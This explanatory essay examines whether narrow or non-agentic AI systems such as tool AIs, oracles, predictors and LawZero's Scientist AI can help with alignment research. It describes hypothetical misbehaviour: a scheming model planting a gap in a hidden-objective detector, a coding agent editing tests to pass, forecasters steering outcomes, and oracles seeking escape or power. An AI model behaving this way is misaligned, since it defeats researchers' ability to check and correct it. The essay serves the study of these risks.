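# Narrow and Non-Agentic AI Systems as Aids to Alignment Research

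## What narrow and non-agentic systems are and why alignment researchers want them

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Many of them expect AI systems to take over part of this work, but they disagree about which kind of system should. One proposal is to rely on systems that have no goals of their own. Such a system might search for mathematical proofs, output the probability of an experimental result, or answer questions about the research literature and do nothing else. Supporters hope these systems can speed up alignment research before developers build more dangerous ones. Sceptics doubt that a system without goals can be useful for hard research, and some also doubt that anyone can divide the hardest part of the research into tasks that such a system could do.

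### Alignment research and the fear of sabotage

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defined "intent alignment" as the property that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants it to do. This is separate from how well the system does it. A translation program that garbles a rare language lacks skill, but one that softens every insult because the people who rated its output in training preferred pleasant reading has learned to produce pleasant text instead of accurate translations.

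*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which training can instil the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers write an objective that can be met in a way they did not intend, and the system meets it that way. In goal misgeneralisation, the written objective may be good, but the system learns a different goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and testing but not afterwards. The system therefore passes its tests, which is one reason so much alignment research concerns checking whether a system has learned the intended goal.

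Some alignment researchers train models and measure how often they misbehave. Others examine a network's internal computations, prove theorems about idealised learners, or argue about what it would mean for a system to have a goal at all. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts this work by how people can check it. Experiments can check empirical alignment research, and formal methods can check mathematical results. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, which neither can easily check.

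Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research because working out how to build superintelligence safely might take a great deal of labour, which might have to be done quickly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the scenarios that frighten him most are those in which AI systems greatly accelerate the development of further AI systems. Safety research done at human speed would then fall behind unless AI systems accelerated it as well.

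This makes alignment research depend on assistants that might themselves be misaligned. The most serious worry is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. For example, a laboratory might ask a model to write a test that detects hidden objectives in next year's models. A scheming model could write one that catches the examples the laboratory planted to check the test but misses the objective the model itself holds.

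To do this on purpose, the model needs a persistent goal, meaning an objective that it carries from one task or conversation to the next. The gap in the test would advance that goal only months later, in conversations that the model will take no part in, so an objective that ended with the present task would give it no reason to leave the gap. The model also needs to know enough about laboratories and training to work out that a good test would hinder that goal, and it has to choose its present answer for the sake of the later effect. Without a persistent goal, a model with the same knowledge and skill may still write an excellent test or a terrible one, but it has no reason to do either for the sake of a later outcome.

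An assistant can pursue an outcome during a task without having persistent goals. For example, a coding system that works for an hour to make a program pass its tests has a goal for that hour. It may cheat, perhaps by editing the tests, but it has no reason to keep cheating once the task ends. Lacking persistent goals is therefore a weaker condition than lacking goals altogether, but it is enough to remove the motive for the long-range sabotage that worries Carlsmith most.

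A system with no hidden aims can still cause harm. Carlsmith lists evaluation as a separate problem from scheming, because people need some way to tell good automated research from bad, and an honest mistake can mislead them as thoroughly as a planted one. In *What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research*, a 2019 online discussion, two participants disagreed about how serious this problem is for such a system. One held that the main danger is systematic misleading, so an assistant must report well-calibrated uncertainty along with its results. The person who had opened the discussion was less worried, arguing that if an assistant rates a flaw in a safety proposal as 5% likely when the true figure is 95%, the researcher has still learned of a flaw he had not thought of and can ignore the number. That reply works when an assistant raises a suspicion, which a person then investigates,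 but much less well when it gives reassurance, because nobody investigates a flaw that the assistant never raised.

### Two separate properties

A narrow system is competent in one bounded kind of task, whatever its inner workings. An agent chooses actions over several steps to bring about an outcome. A non-agentic system does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world. Unlike narrowness, agency depends on how a system arrives at what it does.

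Agents and non-agentic systems choose their outputs by different criteria. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $w$ the state of the world afterwards. A non-agentic system in effect picks the $y$ that maximises $s(x,y)$, a measure of how well the output fits the input, such as the validity of a proof or the accuracy of a label. An agent picks the $y$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(w)\mid x,y]$, the expected value, by some standard $U$, of the world after it outputs $y$. A system that forecasts bank failures by maximising $s$ gives the forecast that the evidence supports. If it instead maximises a $U$ that rewards forecasts for coming true, its best forecast may be a loud prediction of collapse, because that can start a run on the bank.

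The two formulas describe behaviour, and neither can be read directly from a neural network's internals. Developers who train a network only on $s$ therefore still have to check whether it behaves as the formula describes. Both properties also come in degrees, since a system can cover two fields or twenty and plan over two steps or two thousand.

| | Non-agentic | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A protein-structure predictor, which takes a sequence of amino acids and outputs a shape | A chess engine, which chooses moves in order to reach checkmate |
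| **Broad** | A pretrained language model, which outputs probabilities for the next word in text on any subject | A general assistant that plans a software project, runs commands, reads the results and continues for hours |

The fear of scheming is about broad agents, which know enough to recognize what a safety test is for and also choose actions for their results. A developer can instead make a system narrower or less agentic. Bengio and colleagues list several separate ways to do this: restricting the system's knowledge to one domain, restricting the scope of its actions, shortening its planning horizon, or having a trustworthy non-agentic system veto its dangerous actions.

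A narrow system is safe because it lacks the knowledge to form a dangerous plan. Developers can see this protection weaken each time someone widens the system's field to meet the needs of the research. A broad non-agentic system may know everything it would need to carry out a dangerous plan, and it is safe only as long as nothing in it uses that knowledge to steer events. If training has produced such steering, the developers may see no outward change. Alignment research draws on computer science, mathematics, psychology and philosophy, so a researcher would like an assistant with wide knowledge and no aims. Broad non-agentic systems therefore attract most of the hope, and they also attract most of the argument because their failure can be hard to see.

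Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave this way of thinking its most general form. He observed that studies of superintelligence had modelled it on an idealised human decision maker, a single mind that maximises a utility function, while actual AI development was producing systems quite unlike minds. In his account, AI progress can continue through a growing collection of services that each perform some task, agents are one class of product among them, and the system that builds better AI systems need not be an agent itself.

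### Tool, oracle, predictor, microscope AI and STEM AI

Writers on the subject use several names for systems of this kind, and the names mark different restrictions.

Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea of "tool AI" while he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, it first appeared in July 2011, in Karnofsky's discussion of an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, developed it using the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays the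 calculation in a form that a person can inspect, along with the alternatives it considered. On this definition, a tool may reason about actions and their consequences without limit, as long as it does not choose what to display in order to bring about some result.

An "oracle" is a system that acts only by answering the questions put to it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of the idea in 2012. Their definition limits how the system can interact with the world but leaves its inner workings open, and writers have made incompatible assumptions about those workings. Karnofsky objected that earlier discussions imagined either a hostile mind locked in a box or a mind carefully built to want to help, whereas his tool had no motivations at all. The participants in *What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research* also disagreed about what an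 oracle is like inside. One of them pointed out that Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke model the oracle as a reward-maximising agent with the goal of escaping, and that Stuart Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, expects an oracle to seek more computing power and to control its questioners so that they ask only simple questions. The reply was that a system with the goal of escaping is not an oracle, and that these models predate any close study of how systems trained on fixed data behave.

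Both sides had a point. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately model the worst case, reasoning that a safety measure that holds against a hostile oracle will also hold against a harmless one. That is sound practice for designing a box, but it is not evidence that oracles will be hostile. The incentive Russell describes exists only if the system chooses answers for their effect on its future score. Calling a question-answering system an "oracle" does not establish whether it is an agent.

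A "predictor" outputs probabilities of statements or events given information. The most developed proposal is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, a design for a system that generates theories to explain data and then computes how probable an answer is, given a question and its context. It would learn to explain what people say and do, whereas current language models learn to imitate it. A predictor can serve as an oracle if someone asks it questions, but it is defined by what its outputs mean. Of the claims to which a well-functioning predictor gives a probability of 0.8, four in five should turn out to be true.

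"Microscope AI" goes further by removing the model's outputs. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described the idea in 2019 in an account of the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Developers would train a model on a large body of data, then examine its internals to learn what it had learned, instead of running it to get answers. Scientists would gain the knowledge the model extracted from the data and make every decision themselves. The model would have no opportunity to influence anyone through what it writes. The approach depends entirely on interpretability methods good enough to recover the model's knowledge.

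"STEM AI", which Hubinger described in a 2020 survey of safety proposals, restricts a system's subject matter. Developers train the system on mathematics, science and engineering, and keep out data about people as far as they can. A system without a working model of human beings would have trouble deceiving them. Because the protection comes from narrowness, the system could be an agent within its field and still be fairly safe. The exclusion is a serious drawback for alignment research, which includes studying what people want and how AI systems treat them. For example, a STEM AI could prove a theorem about learning algorithms but could not judge whether the theorem captures what people mean by honesty.

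### Hard cases

A chess engine meets the definition of an agent because it examines sequences of moves and selects the one that leads to the best position it can find. It is harmless because it is narrow. In the notation above, the engine maximises $U(w)$, but $w$ ranges only over arrangements of pieces on a board. The engine has no representation of its power supply, its programmer or its opponent's nerves, so no move can score better by affecting them.

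A theorem prover that searches is closer to research. It proposes a step that would reduce a statement to simpler ones, uses a checking program to confirm that the step is legal, and goes back to try another branch when it gets stuck. It stops when nothing remains to prove. Within the formal system, this search is goal-directed behaviour over many steps. Judged by its output, the prover still looks non-agentic to the researcher who receives the proof, because it selected the proof for being valid, without regard to what the researcher would do next.

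*Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a thread from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contains a similar observation about Google Maps. A participant granted that the software has a goal, which is to arrange the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route, but noted that this goal is indifferent to every feature of the world apart from those pixels. On this view, which states of affairs a goal distinguishes matters much more than whether the search process "really" has one. How reassuring this is depends on what the system searches over. Proof steps in a formal language include no instructions for acquiring a second computer, but plans written in English might.

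Pretrained language models are harder to classify. Developers train them to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, before any further training turns them into assistants. A model given the opening of a story in which an AI system plots against its makers will continue the plot, including the character's lies. The character has an objective but does not persist beyond the text. This does not meet the definition of scheming, because the model produces the lies as a likely continuation, not to serve a hidden objective of its own.

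However, text can have effects regardless of what produced it. Laboratories often run language models inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and controls how its outputs are used. If the scaffold executes commands that the model writes, a command written in imitation of a schemer does the same damage as one from a real schemer. Bengio and colleagues count this among the dangers of imitation, because a system that merely copies human goals and ways of thinking could combine them with superhuman speed and skill. A pretrained model therefore fits the definition of a non-agentic system only with a qualification. It has no persistent goal, but it can express any number of temporary ones, depending on the text people give it.

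Suppose someone places a question-answering system in a loop. A short program sends it the question "What should I do next to achieve this result?", carries out the answer, reports what happened and repeats the question. The question-answering system has not changed, and each answer may be only an accurate statement about which action would work. But the program and the system together choose actions over several steps to bring about an outcome, so the combination is an agent. Its goal is written in a line of the program that a person can read and delete, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights. The agent can still be dangerous if the answers are good enough. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could turn a tool into an agent fairly easily, and this loop is an example. Whether a system is non-agentic therefore depends partly on how a laboratory uses it.

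### How the dispute arose

Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made his proposal in 2012 while setting out his objections to donating to the Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute held that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. His second objection, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces for separate debate, was that the institute appeared to neglect the distinction between tools and agents. If developers could build powerful systems with no goals, as they build most other software, giving AI the right goals might never become an urgent problem, and if it did, the tools could help solve it.

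Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and commented that each of Karnofsky's complaints was either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He thought the point about tools was mistaken in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, then wrote a reply, and in the debate that followed he warned against reasoning by analogy from Google Maps to incomparably more complex systems. Neither side could yet point to a system with broad knowledge, agentic or not, so both relied on thought experiments.

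By 2019 language models had begun to make broad non-agentic systems look feasible, and the proposal returned in a more specific form, as a way to do alignment research. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, listed the "success stories" that safety researchers seemed to have in mind. In one, a project with a small lead builds AI research assistants, which might be oracles, imitations of human researchers or narrow systems, and uses them to reach a more lasting solution. He rated this path low on autonomy and technical difficulty, and it required no worldwide agreement to slow down. But his version did not limit the assistants to safety work, so the project could also use them to extend its lead in capabilities.

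*What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research* built on Wei Dai's view that people were neglecting the research-assistant path, and asked what could go wrong with assistants built without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, so it is the most direct known route to goal-seeking behaviour. Some of the post's examples were already possible, such as programs that group alignment articles by topic or recommend related ones. More advanced examples included chatbots that attack safety proposals and summarisers that condense a long argument to both sides' satisfaction. The most advanced was a future system that would invent safety proposals and try to break them.

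In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued that it would be enough to build a system sufficiently capable and aligned to help produce better alignment techniques, rather than solve alignment once and for all. He compared such a system to a minimum viable product. Leike conceded that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good machine-written proposals from ones that merely look good, but he expected AI assistance with the judging to offset much of that difficulty. Christiano said the same year that weak AI systems which help with alignment were a significant part of his optimism, and he considered getting good research out of early systems about as important as doing the research directly. But he gave roughly even odds that AI systems would overtake people at advancing AI before they overtook them at advancing alignment.

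Neither Leike nor Christiano required that the assistant be non-agentic. Leike's plan depends on the assistant being only modestly superhuman and adequately aligned, and Christiano's depends on it becoming useful before it becomes dangerous. Both plans rely on the order in which abilities arrive, and a laboratory could follow either one with an agent. The proposals of Karnofsky, and later of Bengio and colleagues, rely instead on the kind of system being built. This difference has become more important since 2022 because the leading companies have turned their language models into agents. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems became more prone to misaligned and deceptive behaviour as developers trained them with more computing power, and they present their non-agentic design as a way to avoid that trend.

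### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for narrow and non-agentic systems as aids to alignment research comes to this:

1. Such systems can be capable without having goals.
2. Researchers can divide alignment research into tasks that these systems can do.
3. The tasks that resist such division do not decide whether the research succeeds.
4. The total speed-up is large enough to matter.

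In the opening premise, "capable" has to mean capable enough to be worth using in research, since nobody disputes that a pocket calculator lacks goals. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on MIRI's website, argues that AI systems capable of large-scale scientific research will likely pursue unwanted goals. Someone could fully accept this thesis, which appears to contradict the premise, and still hold that a theorem prover or a predictor of experimental results will not have goals, because neither carries out a research programme. Human researchers run the programme and give these systems parts of the work.

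This makes the premise about division important. Tools are best suited to crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as writing a proof that can be checked or forecasting the result of an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as choosing which question to study or judging whether a mathematical definition captures the informal idea behind it, have no such criteria. The more ambitious examples in the 2019 discussion are also fuzzier, and the most ambitious, a system that invents safety proposals and tries to break them, covers much of the daily work of alignment researchers.

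The premise about the resistant tasks matters only because the division of research into crisp tasks will be incomplete. Slow work on the remainder would do little damage if nearly all the research were crisp, but if progress depends on a few fuzzy judgements, fast tools will produce results that no one knows how to use. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the research that experiments and formal methods can check. He proposes doing a huge amount of it first, partly to learn how to automate the conceptual research safely. The conceptual tasks may well be decisive under this plan, but the tools would still be useful if they made those tasks easier to automate later.

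The relevant measure of speed-up is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster a whole research project goes with a tool than without it. A program that finds relevant papers in a minute instead of a day speeds up one step several hundredfold but may hardly speed up the project. How large a multiplier would have to be to matter depends on how fast AI capabilities research is moving, since most tools that help with experiments, code or mathematics help there too. If a tool made both kinds of research three times faster, they would finish in the same order, and everyone else would have a third of the time to prepare. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses the natural response, which is to advance the skills that alignment research needs while pushing general capability as little as possible.

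## Whether a broadly informed predictor can be trained without goals

Few people doubt that a theorem prover can be capable without having goals beyond its proofs. More people doubt this of broad systems, which may have all the knowledge that a dangerous plan would need. Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to design a broad system without goals. It is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025.

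In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the unintended goals of current models to the two stages of their training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and it picks up those goals along with the patterns in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded partly for human approval, and a flattering answer often gets more approval than a true one. The Scientist AI design would address the first problem by changing the training data and the second by restricting what training may reward.

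### How Scientist AI would answer a question

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that first rewrites every source into statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems enter the data as plain facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record of who said what, with the place of publication and the date. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The second statement can be true even if Newton had no apple. Similarly, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a true record of what the society wrote, and the system can still give the claim itself a probability near zero.

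The predictor, written $Q(y\mid x)$, takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and outputs a probability that $y$ is true. For the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the output in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is 0.05. Developers would train $Q$ towards the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the set of $n$ rewritten records and $P_0$ is the prior, a spread of belief over possible causal models of the world before any data come in. The prior favours models with short descriptions, and the data then shift weight towards the models that explain the records well. The training objective $J(Q)$ equals zero only when $Q$ agrees with the posterior on every query.

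Suppose a company announces that its new AI model has no hidden objectives, and that companies make this announcement 99% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false. A predictor that had given the claim a 50% probability should raise it only to about 52%. If an outside auditor then reports the same finding, and such auditors report it for 90% of models without hidden objectives and 20% of models with them, the probability should rise to 83%. A language model that had only learned to continue company announcements would write "no hidden objectives" nearly every time.

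Bengio and colleagues call their predictor honest because its answers, though they can be wrong, depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, and not on what anyone wants to happen.

A single pass through a neural network gives a quick and sometimes incoherent estimate. For harder questions a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the answer. $Q$ judges how likely those statements are, and the system averages over the possibilities:

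$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z_k),$$

where each $z_k$ is a set of proposed statements with truth values drawn from $Q$ itself. For example, a researcher might ask whether a conjecture about neural networks holds, and the Explainer might propose a lemma. If $Q$ gives the lemma a probability of 0.7, and the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.2 if it is false, the average over many draws approaches 0.725. The researcher also sees the lemma, and so knows what to check.

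During training, the Explainer must also include "$x$ is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record reports that someone claimed $x$. This trains $Q$ to estimate the truth of claims that nobody has measured.

Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release the answer. Designers name a harmful event $H$, and the scaffold asks the predictor how likely $H$ is if the answer $q$ goes out and how likely it is if nothing does. It withholds the answer when

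$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release }q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release nothing})\ge\alpha,$$

where $c$ is the context of the query, $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose, and $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42, a rise of 3.7 in the logarithm.

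This guardrail relies on the same predictor it guards, so a single blind spot could lead the predictor to give a dangerous answer and the guardrail to miss it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor.

A more basic difficulty is that Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting step but give no algorithm for it. Most writing about alignment, psychology or politics consists of claims. The predictor would see plain facts mainly in mathematics and the sciences, and would have to apply the distinction between facts and claims to subjects where it had seen almost nothing but claims. In those subjects, the network might learn to treat "this procedure is safe" as meaning "experts would call this procedure safe". The two meanings agree wherever experts are right, so most test questions would not show which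 one the network had learned.

The designers reply that one fact can explain what many people say, in many languages and settings, more simply than a separate account of each person's habits of speech, so training should favour the intended meaning. They present this as an assumption and propose testing it, for example by comparing answers across paraphrases and translations and by checking how the predictor treats a fact and a claim with the same content. The reply is convincing for chemistry, where chemists check what they say against measurements. It is weaker for a young field whose experts may share a mistake, because their shared belief would then explain the records as well as a fact would.

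### Asking for a paper from 2040

A pretrained language model is already a kind of broad predictor, and a researcher could try to get alignment research out of it by choosing the text it continues. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors examined this plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They assumed that the model has no goals and only predicts what would follow the text it receives. They still found a serious danger, because the most likely source of a text that shows very high capability may be another AI system, and an accurate predictor would write what that system would write.

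A researcher might give the model a title page dated March 2040, with an abstract announcing a complete method for detecting hidden objectives, and ask for the rest of the paper. To continue the text well, the model must in effect infer who wrote it. The figures in the first two columns below are invented, and the last column follows from them by Bayes' rule.

| Author | Share of alignment papers in 2040 | Chance that such a paper fits the abstract | Share of the papers that fit |
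|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 1% | 7% |
| Aligned AI | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Misaligned AI | 25% | 20% | 58% |

People write most of the papers in this imagined 2040 but few of the brilliant ones, so the most likely author of a brilliant paper is a misaligned AI, even though the query never mentions AI. That AI might describe a method that detects every hidden objective except the AI's own. The model would reproduce this gap for the same reason it reproduces a character's lies in a story. The model has no persistent goal, but the researcher gets the same sabotaged paper that a scheming assistant would have given him.

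A language model trained on real text would probably treat a title page dated 2040 as fiction, since its training data can't include genuine documents from that year. The continuation would then be no better than a present-day author's guess at future research. The researcher therefore has to make the date convincing, but the more convincing it is, the more the result depends on who will be writing papers in 2040.

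He could ask for less by having the abstract describe an ordinary good paper. If 20% of human papers and 40% of AI papers fit that description, the human share would rise to 43% and the misaligned share would fall to 36%. He could also date the page to a time before capable AI existed. That removes the AI authors, but it limits the paper to what people could have written then, and the more brilliant the paper, the more likely it is that the date is false. Hubinger and his co-authors also considered describing a future in which something had prevented advanced AI and human research had continued for decades. But a capable AI could forge evidence of that future too. Each remedy gives up some of the ability that made the query attractive, or depends on the model predicting as if an unlikely story were true.

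With Scientist AI, the researcher can instead supply a finished proposal and ask for the probability that the method detects hidden objectives, with that claim stated as a fact about the world. The predictor treats the proposal as something an unknown author wrote, so it considers the author's possible motives when assessing whether to believe it. This helps with judging a paper, but someone still has to write one. Bengio and colleagues claim that their predictor would keep all of a language model's expressive power, because one could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking how probable each possible next word is. A laboratory that used it this way to write a paper from 2040 would face the same mixture of authors.

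### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 98% chance if they panic, and they panic whenever a trusted forecast puts the chance at 50% or more. A forecast of either 30% or 98% would be accurate if published, but the expected squared error is 0.21 for the first and about 0.02 for the second, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict. If developers scored a forecasting system on what happened after they published its answers, training would favour a system that causes bank runs. LawZero gives a similar example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup result accurately, so he forecasts a defeat and then throws the game.

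Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which he and Xavier O'Rorke described in 2017, removes this incentive by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. A random device sometimes erases the answer before anyone sees it. When it does, an automatic process later compares the stored answer with the outcome and awards a score, and when people do read the answer, the score is zero whatever happens. With $E$ for erasure, $a$ for the answer and $w$ for the world afterwards, the oracle's expected score is

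$$P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(a,w)\mid E].$$

An answer cannot raise this quantity by influencing readers, because the formula includes only cases where no one reads the answer. The best answer about the bank is 30%. Armstrong's practice is to design for the worst case, so the method is meant to work even if the oracle is an agent that cares only about its score.

It has several weaknesses. The answer describes a world in which nobody received it, so the oracle cannot predict the effects of people following its advice. Scoring has to wait for the outcome, so a forecast about 2040 would not be scored until 2040. Other oracles can also bring back the original problem. If a laboratory consults a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased, and vice versa, both can forecast a panic, and each erased forecast will come true because people read the other one.

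The method controls what the oracle is scored on, but it cannot guarantee what the network learns from the scores. A network could do well on erased answers during training and still learn a different goal, through the misgeneralisation described earlier. In 2019 Wei Dai observed that the method amounts to supervised learning on a randomly chosen subset of questions, so it has the same uncertainties as ordinary supervised learning.

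To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, Bengio and colleagues similarly proposed in 2025 that Scientist AI could make its forecasts for a simulated world in which it does not exist or does not affect anything else. The 2026 design lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers and relies instead on consequence-invariant training, in which no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This rule covers the objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. Records of what happens after release may be used as ordinary data in a later training run, but never in the current one.

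The bank still needs a forecast, and Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold. It looks for a value $q$ that remains correct once published:

$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\operatorname{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the released answer, and $\operatorname{do}$ means that the predictor treats the release as an intervention and works out its effects. Both 30% and 98% satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm.

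Sometimes no value satisfies the equation. Suppose regulators would rescue a bank after any forecast of 50% or more, cutting its chance of failure from 70% to 5%. Every forecast would then be wrong once published. The designers allow the scaffold to release the value with the smallest error, which here is just under 50%, and the bank would then have a 70% chance of failing. A forecast of 70% would be less accurate but would probably save the bank. Someone has to decide whether accuracy or the rescue matters more, and the design puts this decision in readable code instead of the network's weights.

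The designers also define consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetry. Take two futures that share the same past and have equal probability under the prior, such as heads and tails for a fair coin tossed after the predictor's release. Let $\sigma$ swap them, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor $Q$ with the two futures exchanged throughout. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, $J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$ and each update to the predictor is as probable after the swap as before it. Training that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test, because swapping heads and tails would change a predictor's score.

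Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry, and illustrate it with a marker that moves left or right along a number line while published forecasts influence each step. A predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards zero, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. So the protection covers only outcomes that have an equally probable counterpart. Counterparts are easy to find for coin tosses, but it is much less clear what the counterpart would be to people losing the ability to shut an AI system down. The designers call this caveat critical but do not analyse it, and they say that the symmetry is hard to test by observing a system's answers.

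A laboratory could also weaken the rule through the way it chooses designs. Suppose it trains a new predictor each year, notices which designs serve its customers best and builds on those. Each training run may obey the rule, but over several generations the laboratory is selecting designs for their consequences. This pressure is much weaker than reinforcement learning, but the designers' proof does not cover it because the proof concerns a single training run.

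### Goals that nobody rewarded

Training might produce a system that steers outcomes even if it never rewards steering. To predict companies, chess players and scheming AI systems, a network has to represent how they plan, so it will contain machinery for planning. In 2019 Hubinger and co-authors described how training might produce a network that runs its own search, aimed at something other than the training objective. Such an inner optimiser could give accurate answers for as long as accuracy served its goal.

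Bengio and colleagues reply with a counting argument. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event $H$ over the whole deployment by more than a chosen amount, $A_{\text{safe}}$. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, so that those in one band disagree with the posterior to about the same total extent. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is that at every step of training

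$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion were dangerous initially, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one would be at most one in a billion.

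The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times what it was before, so it is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, and the average over all bands has the same upper bound. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small, and the argument that they are small is informal.

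For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the designers argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 important turns in each user's conversations. If each of these errors were made by 1% of the predictors in a band, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They describe this as a heuristic, and the theorem does not assume independence.

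The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal. A network that has learned one false generalisation, such as that users who sound cheerful are in no danger, could make all 10,000 errors for that single reason. If the errors always occur together, the fraction is 1%. Such a network counts as dangerous even though nothing in it aims at harm, because the definition is based on effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors can cease to be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors with the same loss commonly differ.

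The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence invariance. Training contains no signal about harm, so it could make dangerous predictors much more common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does select for, such as fit to the data. People who worry about inner optimisers suspect such a link, since a network that plans internally may be better at predicting planners. The absence of a reward for harm is good evidence that training does not push directly towards $H$. It is much weaker evidence against capable predictors tending to contain planners, or against those planners coming to control the answers.

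Nobody can yet compute either quantity. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them cannot be used to study the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would lie. The designers propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This could refute their argument, but they accept that finding none would not confirm it. For readers who reject the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$, they offer a weaker result. With enough computing power, $Q$ approaches the posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result requires the further assumption that the posterior is safe over a whole deployment, and it does not cover the imperfect predictors that appear along the way.

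The Explainer offers some protection of a different kind. A false reassurance that comes with reasons requires a chain of stated claims, and $Q$ has to assign each claim a probability consistent with the rest, so deception reduces accuracy at several points instead of one. But a network may hold information that it never expresses in words. Getting a model to report what it internally represents is an open problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and the designers say they have only partly addressed it.

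The posterior could also include the hypothesis that a hidden malicious agent produced some of the data. The designers point out that a predictor can represent such an agent without being one. If the evidence supported the hypothesis, an honest predictor would forecast more harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This works well when the predictor represents the malicious agent accurately, but it does not remove the danger from an inner optimiser whose answers depart from the posterior.

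### Harms outside the proof

The proof covers only one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover isolated honest mistakes, misuse of an honest predictor, or agents built around it, as LawZero (2026) stated when it announced the paper. The paper also does not address hostile queries or interacting predictors.

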